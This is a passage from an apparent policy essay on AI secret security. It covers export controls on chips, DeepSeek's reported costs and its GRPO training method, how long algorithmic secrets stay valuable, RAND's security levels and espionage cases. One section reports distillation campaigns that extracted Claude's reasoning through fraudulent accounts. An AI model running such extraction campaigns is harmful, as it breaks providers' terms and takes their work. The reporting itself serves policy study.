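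China also rents many chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total, but about a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The companies could have got these chips only by renting or smuggling them.

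ChinaTalk's model suggests that the November rule could slow China's growth in compute by about six months. The delay by the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, so a six-month delay would require stopping somewhat over half of that compute. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, and it asks whether Chinese companies will now try harder to steal methods from American ones. They would have good reason to, since better methods are one of the few ways to get more out of the chips they already have.

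### Why China can't just make its own

Pakistan overcame its lack of fissile material by learning to enrich uranium. China is likewise trying to learn to make its own advanced AI chips, and is finding it very hard.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its whole output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

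The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's entire usable supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

China also lacks the machines that print the finest circuits, which limits how many transistors its factories can fit on a chip. Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own machines until after 2030. A spy could steal drawings of such a machine, as Khan did with centrifuges, but its makers also rely on specialised suppliers and a great deal of tacit knowledge.

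Chips are very hard to learn to make but easier to buy, smuggle or rent. By contrast, almost every country that wanted a bomb found fissile material hard to get by any route.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than these figures suggest. At the same growth rate as before, a 16-to-1 gap in chips would by itself put China about a year behind. Yet its best models match the test scores that American models reached about six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. National totals are a rough guide, since no single company controls all of a country's chips, and test scores can overstate a model's ability. But the short delay makes it unlikely that Chinese companies are also far behind in their methods.

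They may owe part of this to distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation captures some of the benefit of another company's methods without revealing them. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have kept up only through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. China rejects the accusation, and Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these companies and supports the controls.

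### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called V3 and reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and many people concluded that chips hardly mattered.

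The $5.6 million covered only the computing for the final training run. DeepSeek calculated it by pricing about 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, as if it had rented the chips. DeepSeek stated in its report that this excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method to see how much difference it makes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware and that its total capital spending on servers was around $1.6 billion.

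DeepSeek's figure therefore says little about what it cost to develop V3. It is a better guide to what V3 would have cost a thief with the complete recipe. The thief could have skipped the failed experiments and rented chips for a single run, though they would still have needed the data and some very good engineers. (In reality DeepSeek published much of the recipe, so nobody had to steal it.)

The final run used 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules of the time, and it took a little under two months. These chips do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. If a foreign data centre rented DeepSeek 2,048 of them today, the total would be nearly three times the new limit. With 760 chips, just within the limit, the same run would take about five months, assuming the work divided equally well among fewer chips.

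V3 is now far behind the best models, which take much more compute to train, so the November limit would be a much bigger obstacle to a company trying to build one of them. But a company with a good enough recipe wouldn't need a licence to train a model like the one that alarmed Wall Street in 2025.

### The foreign companies behind American chips

Most of the leading AI chips are American designs, but the United States can't make them alone. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Japanese companies supply other factory equipment and many of the specialised chemicals.

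The chip barrier therefore already depends on these countries' governments and companies. China's access to chip-making equipment has shrunk because Japan and the Netherlands, as well as the United States, restricted exports, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* likewise says that American and allied equipment controls have held back SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors.

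China benefits when the partners' controls fail. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, a domestic substitute for foreign chips, which found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

The United States can pressure foreign suppliers because it claims the right to license many chips made abroad with American technology. The November rule also made it harder for chip factories to supply Chinese designers without a licence, and TSMC and Samsung have reportedly begun to pause some shipments. But American law does not cover everything that the country's partners sell. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) mentions Senate proposals to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, which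 suggests that some senators still see gaps.

ASML can build its machines without knowing how OpenAI trains a model, and TSMC can make a chip without seeing the training code that will run on it. An AGI project restricted to Americans could keep its methods secret from both companies, but it would still need them and their governments to keep chips away from its rivals.

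## How long an algorithmic secret stays valuable

An AGI project could hide its methods from every chip maker and spy and still lose its advantage, because rivals might discover the same methods themselves. This also limits how much a single leak helps a rival. If the rival would have found a method by October anyway, a spy who delivers it in April saves only six months. Some people conclude that leaks hardly matter, but that argument is less convincing when a spy keeps sending new methods, and a few months could be worth much more if AI starts to speed up AI research.

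### How a secret expires

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life by how long it takes for something better to replace it and how long it takes for somebody else to find it independently. They write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years.

An insight can stay useful long after others would have discovered it, or become obsolete before they do. Nothing has fully replaced the transformer in the nine years since Google's researchers published it. But Google probably couldn't have kept it secret for that long, since other researchers were already using attention in translation software. A trick for getting more speed out of a particular chip may be hard for others to find, yet worthless once the next chip comes out.

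How long independent discovery takes also depends on who is looking. A method that another leading company would find in three months might take a small start-up three years, so the same secret gives a longer advantage over the start-up.

The time a leak saves the recipient therefore has an upper limit:

Time saved = the earlier of (date the rival would have found it, date something better replaces it) − date of the leak

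Suppose a company finds a method in January that doubles what each chip can do. A rival would find it on its own in September, and a better method will replace it the following March. If the method leaks in April, the rival gains five months of use, or eleven if it would never have found the method itself. If the rival spends $20 million a month on training, five months of early use would be worth about $100 million to it.

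This can understate the harm. A rival that releases a better model five months early may keep some of the customers it wins. New methods also tend to build on old ones, so a rival that gets one early may find the next one early too.

The same limit applied to the Manhattan Project's spies, who saved the Soviet Union perhaps two or three years. But a bomb design hardly loses value with age, since a bomb built to the 1945 design would still destroy a city. AI training methods lose value quickly, and almost nobody would want a language model trained with the best methods of 2020.

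### Learning a method without stealing it

Rivals often find the same method because they have read the same papers, run into the same problems, and can test many ideas cheaply. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, large language models improved through reinforcement learning. Frequent rediscovery could explain such small leads, though Brundage also notes that people take secrets with them when they change companies.

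Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that rivals and other outsiders may also be able to infer part of a released model's design from its test scores, its answers and the time it takes to produce them. For example, a long pause before each answer suggests that the model is doing extra computation.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is another route. One common use today is to make training data, according to Helen Toner (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

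Distilling a competitor's model to build a rival product breaks the competitor's terms of service. Whether it is also trade-secret theft is less clear, but Toner says it could be if it lets a company recreate the competitor's training data. Distillation works even when the competitor keeps its recipe secret.

### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model. Working through problems at length made it much better at difficult maths and programming. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. It did not publish the details of its method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

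DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months later, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not completely caught up. Meta's Llama had taken more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4.

DeepSeek also published a description of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the right format. The researchers did not reward or punish individual reasoning steps.

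Their training algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

Advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0 (ignoring the reward for format). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. The usual algorithm, PPO, uses a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't need that model, so it uses less memory and compute.

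Over 10,400 training steps, the first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students. Its answers became much longer, although nobody had told it to think for longer, and it began to check its own work. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. For R1, the researchers added training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before the reinforcement learning, and more rounds of training afterwards.

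The central idea is short: give a good language model hard problems with checkable answers, and reward it for getting them right. Someone who guessed this from using o1 would still have had to make it work at scale. But DeepSeek was already working on the problem. Its researchers described GRPO in a February 2024 paper, seven months before o1-preview came out. This is good evidence that they developed at least part of R1's method themselves.

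Some people think DeepSeek also copied from OpenAI. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. Brundage wrote in 2025 that he had not seen conclusive proof of this.

In a later version of DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The researchers say they did not add these answers intentionally. Their statement covers only the base model's training text, so it doesn't rule out distillation at a later stage. However, if their account of R1-Zero is accurate, that model learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples, and distillation would have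 been more useful for polishing R1 than for the main breakthrough.

OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted about four months from the release of o1-preview, and longer if we count from when OpenAI first got the method to work. DeepSeek then published a paper with a working recipe that everyone else could use. A company that rediscovers a secret may publish it, and the original developer then loses its advantage over all its other rivals at once.

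### The distillation accusations

In a letter sent on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the US House committee on competition with China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. OpenAI began raising such concerns privately soon after R1's release, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

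Eleven days later, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the companies went through resellers because it doesn't sell Claude in China. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

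DeepSeek's share was about 1 per cent of the total, but that could still have helped. Guo and colleagues used only 66,000 pairs of answers to train the model that scored R1's helpfulness, so 150,000 good exchanges would help considerably at that stage. They would make almost no difference to the base model, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, a competitor began collecting the new model's outputs almost immediately. Anthropic bases its accusations on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

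On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", run mainly from China, to distil American models. The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). China's foreign ministry called the charge "slander", according to 4o4 AI's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, which cites Ars Technica. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to list and sanction the organisations responsible, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

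In a passage quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios conceded that models made through distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese companies at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She told the Senate that public information doesn't show how large a role it plays, and that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative".

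### Did American companies pull years ahead?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" between companies, between countries, and between private and open models, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. He expected a few American companies to be years ahead unless they instantly leaked their secrets.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a rough test of how long an algorithmic secret stays valuable. The best ones now come mostly from Chinese companies. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, so the lag has grown slightly at most. The lag is longer on some individual skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

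| What Epoch AI measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures could be too low, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which would raise the four-month figure to nearly eight months. According to the same analysis, the figures could also be too high, because people often test open Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

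A lag in months also leaves out how far ahead the best model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the calculation takes an open model's score and finds the first closed model that reached it. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to reach that score. Companies also keep some models unreleased, so their real lead may be longer than outsiders can measure.

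Even after these corrections, there is little sign of a lead measured in years. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to pull away if they kept their secrets, and they did not pull away. But he also predicted that they would fail to keep their secrets by the middle of 2026, and a small gap fits his view if the secrets leaked. The gap clearly contradicts his view only if the companies kept their secrets, and outsiders don't know whether they did.

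### Why a small gap can't show its cause

A lag of about four months has several possible explanations. Chinese companies might steal American methods and need four months to put them to use. They might find the same methods themselves four months later. Or they might wait for an American model to come out, distil it, and spend four months training and testing the result. All of these could produce roughly the same gap, so its length alone is no reason to prefer one explanation. All three are probably happening to some extent, along with researchers changing jobs.

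Other kinds of evidence are more useful, but how much of it exists depends on how the method spread. Independent discovery often leaves a trail of earlier papers, as it did with GRPO. Distillation leaves records with the company that runs the model. A method that somebody passes on in conversation may leave no record. So the lack of public proof that spies supplied a particular method is only weak evidence that they didn't.

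The value of secrecy depends partly on the true mix. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can easily remember them and pass them on. He would focus mainly on protecting weights, though he thinks some algorithmic secrets probably deserve protection for a time. Aschenbrenner replies that keeping 90 per cent of the current research speed as a national advantage is better than having everything stolen.

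In his example, security slows a year's progress by 10 per cent, or about 1.2 months. That delay is worthwhile if security sets rivals back by more than 1.2 months a year. It would easily be worthwhile if leaks saved rivals four months a year, but if they would rediscover nearly everything within a few weeks anyway, security on this scale would shrink the lead it was supposed to protect.

### When a few months are worth a lot

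Aschenbrenner argues that the length of the lead will matter most when AI systems approach or exceed human ability. He writes that a lead of one or two years would give the leader a reasonable margin to make its systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race. Toner says that companies increasingly use their own models to automate their work, and that many AI researchers think this could start a runaway feedback loop.

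A rough calculation shows how much this could change. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, four months of progress is worth a factor of about 1.4. Suppose AI made research on algorithms ten times as fast. Four months would then contain 40 months of progress at the old rate, worth a factor of about 39. (Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow it down.)

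The same acceleration would make each secret obsolete sooner. A method that would have lasted a year might last about five weeks, so it could be out of date before a thief finished a training run with it. This would reduce the value of a single stolen document and increase the value of a steady supply.

A steady supply of stolen secrets is much more useful than a single theft. Suppose a rival finds every method by itself 12 months after the leader does. On 1 January, a spy gives the rival everything the leader knows, then sends nothing more. The two companies' methods are equally good that day, but the leader keeps inventing. By the end of the year the rival is 12 months behind again, and at the usual rate of progress its methods are a third as efficient as the leader's.

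If the spy instead sends everything new once a month, the rival is never more than about a month behind, and the leader's methods are at most 10 per cent more efficient than the rival's. Even if the rival needs another three months to start using each method, it stays within about four months of the leader for as long as the spy keeps reporting.

No real spy would see everything, but the example shows why long-term access matters more for stealing AI secrets than it did for stealing bomb designs. The Soviet Union needed only one copy of the plutonium bomb's design and a second to check it against. It had already tested the bomb by the time Fuchs confessed in 1950. Catching a spy at an AI company after several years would still cut the rival off from the methods the company invented afterwards.

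## How well AI companies guard their methods now

How much danger an allied participant would add depends partly on how well AI companies already keep spies out. The companies have been tightening their security, but probably not enough to stop a determined government. Some people say China already has spies inside the leading companies. They may be right, but nobody has proved it publicly.

### Five levels of protection

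In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level describes the protection a company would probably need to stop attackers of a certain strength from learning its methods.

| Level | Attackers | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
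| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal gang or industrial spies |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state support | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The budgets are upper limits for a single operation. Level 3 also covers disgruntled employees, who have far less money than a criminal gang but already have access.

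The most capable states can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year. A $10 million operation that obtained something like the Chinchilla rule could save a rival $100 million or more on one large training run.

Even at level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that a company could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment site, gives an idea of how large such operations can be. Brundage writes that it reportedly cost around $1 billion, and that the United States and Israel sabotaged Natanz even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect it.

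The levels are cumulative. A company that soundproofs its meeting rooms but leaves files on a public server has not reached level 4, because a hobbyist could find the files. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

### Why people worry the experts most

RAND's researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended in person and ten remotely. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length. The participants judged which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out and how well different defences would work. The researchers then looked for where attackers seemed stronger than the defences, and adjusted the five levels accordingly.

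The final list has 44 routes of attack in nine categories, ranging from software flaws to armed break-ins. The researchers took 38 from an earlier RAND study on protecting weights and added six because methods, unlike weights, can leak through what people say and show. Five of those six involve talking to, watching or overhearing people.

The experts worried most about human sources. A spy may bribe, threaten or befriend an employee, or apply for a job at the company. An employee can also give away a secret without meeting a spy, by saying too much at a conference or over dinner.

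The experts thought that even the weakest attackers could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because the company has made a mistake.

Of the 20 participants, only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so they were well placed to judge how an attacker would get in, but less able to judge how much a researcher could do with one overheard remark or how much a given rule would slow research.

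### How to share a recipe without giving it away

The experts strongly agreed that companies should use compartmentalization to protect their methods. To show how it works, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

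With no security rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1 the company has better passwords and keeps records of messages, but any employee can still open the recipe. The higher levels change what Chen sees:

- At level 2, the training team keeps the recipe to itself. Chen asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary. This relies mainly on managers using good judgement.
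- At level 3, the recipe belongs to a project codenamed ALPINE and Chen's work to one codenamed SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two projects.
- At level 4, two ALPINE employees have to approve the request. Each project has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Chen's copy also carries a unique marker, which would help the company trace a leak to her.
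- At level 5, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators, a security officer reviews the answer, and it reaches her building on a removable drive under a rule that two people must be present.

Limiting how many people can read the recipe lowers the chance that one of them is a spy. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy (an invented figure). The chance that at least one reader is a spy is about 63 per cent if 1,000 people have access, but about 3 per cent if only 30 do.

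But Dr Chen is an easy case, because she can do her job with a harmless summary. If the secret were the Chinchilla rule, any summary that helped the data team would reveal nearly all of it.

### What the strictest levels would cost researchers

At level 4, researchers could work remotely only from a few approved offices. They would have to report certain personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and let the company review their publications. Guards could search their bags when they left a secure area. The company would also make them take holidays, partly because a stand-in might notice something suspicious.

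Level 5 would rule out remote work on secret methods. Researchers might have to live on or beside the site, and those on the most sensitive projects could work on only one at a time. The one-project limit would be especially awkward in AI, where researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

Level-5 secrets would also require a security clearance from a single country and would not be routinely shared with foreign staff or governments. That would exclude many of the people who do the work. Researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States, and Americans 37 per cent, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo quoted by the Romanian news channel Antena 3. For this reason, Brundage considers it unworkable to require clearances for everyone at the leading American companies, and warns that extreme measures could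 destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

Isolating engineers would also benefit competitors. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. The scientists at Los Alamos accepted similar isolation, but they were trying to win a war, and no rival start-ups were offering them jobs.

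The experts at RAND's workshop disagreed about soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding. Several with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money, but most who had worked in intelligence thought them essential against a foreign state. Each group may be generalising from the attackers it knows best.

People who wanted strict security and people who worried about its effect on productivity mostly agreed that the threat was real and that the loss of productivity would be large. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth so much disruption. The answer depends partly on how long those secrets will last, since few researchers would want to move into a guarded compound to protect a trick that competitors will discover within months.

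### What the companies do now

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into the companies' defences. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

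Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets employees strictly, controls their access and monitors them for signs of risk. In a filing with American regulators before its shares began trading in November 2026, it said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

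These measures resemble parts of RAND's level 3, which includes screening new employees, monitoring insiders and keeping projects formally separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers may already have most of what levels 1 and 2 require, and that level 3 is achievable because defence contractors work similarly.

Outsiders can't confidently say which level a company has reached. The statements in the Financial Times describe what the companies do rather than how well it works. A turnstile keeps a Meta advertising manager out of the Superintelligence Lab, but it doesn't stop a researcher there who has agreed to help a foreign government.

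AI companies have not claimed to be safe from the strongest attackers. Brundage wrote in 2025 that some admitted they could not yet stop sophisticated states and were gradually working towards it, while others weren't aiming to. He blamed competition, saying that a company would soon lose its place at the frontier if it halved its research speed to improve security, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor.

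### Anthropic's accidental leaks

In March 2026 Anthropic twice exposed internal material by mistake, without any espionage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the company first left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about Mythos, a powerful model it had not yet announced. The company then leaked the source code of its AI coding tool.

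Days later Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Somebody had uploaded the original code to a public software library along with the finished program. The company blamed human error in packaging the release and said no sensitive customer data or passwords had leaked. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

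Neither leak in March included a model's weights, and nothing in Nolan's report suggests that either revealed how Anthropic trains its models. The code belonged to the tool's harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits to follow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among inference insights, so by their definition Anthropic leaked algorithmic insights. A competitor could study the code and improve its own programming tool without buying more chips.

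Someone also reportedly gained access to Mythos that year through a link to a contractor. That access could have helped with distillation but would not have revealed the training recipe.

What the leaks suggest about Anthropic's habits is more worrying than what they revealed. Hiring former intelligence officers to watch for Chinese agents does not prevent a company from accidentally publishing half a million lines of code. RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit weaknesses such as badly configured systems.

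### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device in a San Francisco conference room. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

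The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations and alleged that he used AI chatbots to help build and hide a recorder. OpenAI says its security team also used AI to identify the person responsible.

Investigators found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation. One of the meetings was with representatives of a foreign government. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have said they have no evidence he acted for a foreign state.

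OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about files, but it doesn't rule out a leak through a recording of a meeting. Executives probably discuss plans and results more often than the details of training, but a competitor who heard that a new method had halved the cost of a training run would know what to look for.

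Earlier in 2026, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his in California and shared his love of climbing. He turned down a dinner invitation. After meeting her again near his hotel the next day, he reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy.

A member of that team said that suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year and that many involved the AI division. The increase may partly reflect better reporting, since employees who have heard about such approaches are more likely to recognise one. The story also shows that vigilance can work, because the engineer became suspicious and had somebody at Google to tell.

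The New York Times named Russia, Persian Gulf states and competing companies as spying threats, as well as China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). It reported that the Trump administration had disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft. The strike force had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House rejected the criticism and pointed to a 42 per cent rise in counter-intelligence arrests in 2025.

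### Whether spies are already inside

Marc Andreessen assumes, without proof, that the American companies are "fully penetrated", which is the strongest version of the claim that China already gets everything. Jacob Coxon, who made a similar claim in autumn 2026, was better placed to know because he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving Anthropic that September.

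Coxon said on a podcast that China already had spies at both companies. When the host asked how sure he was, he answered "90%", according to Antena 3, which took its account from the South China Morning Post. Antena 3's report gives no evidence for that figure. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon was also arguing that the United States would gain little by racing ahead, since China could steal its advances at any time. This fitted his wider warnings that companies were moving too fast.

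His figure is less extreme than it sounds. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, a workforce of 2,300 has a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one. Los Alamos had a higher rate, with at least three spies among about two thousand Americans. The chance per employee at AI companies could easily be higher or lower than 1 in 1,000. A researcher would not normally know what his employer's security staff had found.

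Triolo has a point too, because a confident claim without evidence can cast suspicion on all Chinese colleagues in a field that depends heavily on them. Nationality would also have been a poor way to identify the Manhattan Project's spies, several of whom were American.

Even if Coxon is right, China may not get everything. A spy in the sales department may never see a training recipe, and a spy on one research project would learn little about the others if the company keeps each project's information well separated. For Andreessen's claim to be true, China would need spies in the right places, or hackers who can read the files of several projects for a long time without getting caught.

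In November 2026 newspapers carried an apparent warning from US intelligence of a total Chinese effort to steal AI and chip technology. One report, the Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), drew mainly on a Wall Street Journal article, which Mint republished as *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. That article describes officials' fears and a long history of Chinese spying, including the theft of F-35 fighter designs and genetically modified corn seed. One European agency estimated that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state. This makes attempts on AI companies very likely, but it is not evidence that a particular attempt succeeded.

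The scandal that prompted the article is also unresolved. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed whom American officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, citing advice from senior levels of the US government that his return posed no risk to national security. Jensen Huang has told Congress that he does not believe she was a spy, and China calls the allegation unsubstantiated. The affair has raised questions about smuggled chips but has little to do with training methods.

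There is firmer evidence for two other kinds of Chinese activity, neither of which requires a spy on the staff:

- Distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said that Chinese companies were using it against leading American models, as Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports.
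- Hacking. Google's researchers reported in the same month that Chinese hackers had targeted private AI research and models. Another group has been sending fake messages to AI policy experts at American think tanks, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*.

Linwei Ding's conviction is the clearest public proof that an insider took AI secrets from a leading American company, although the judge acquitted him of espionage. Other thefts may not be public, because spies try to avoid leaving evidence and governments often keep what they know secret. The public learned that George Koval had spied for the Soviet Union at Oak Ridge more than 60 years after he worked there.

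Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If the officials are right, some thefts have probably gone unnoticed.

A capable state could probably learn a short method that a thousand employees know, and may well have done so already. A long recipe that thirty people can access would be much harder to get. The claim that allies would add almost nothing to the risk is therefore much more convincing for short, widely known methods.

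### AI assistants that can read all the code

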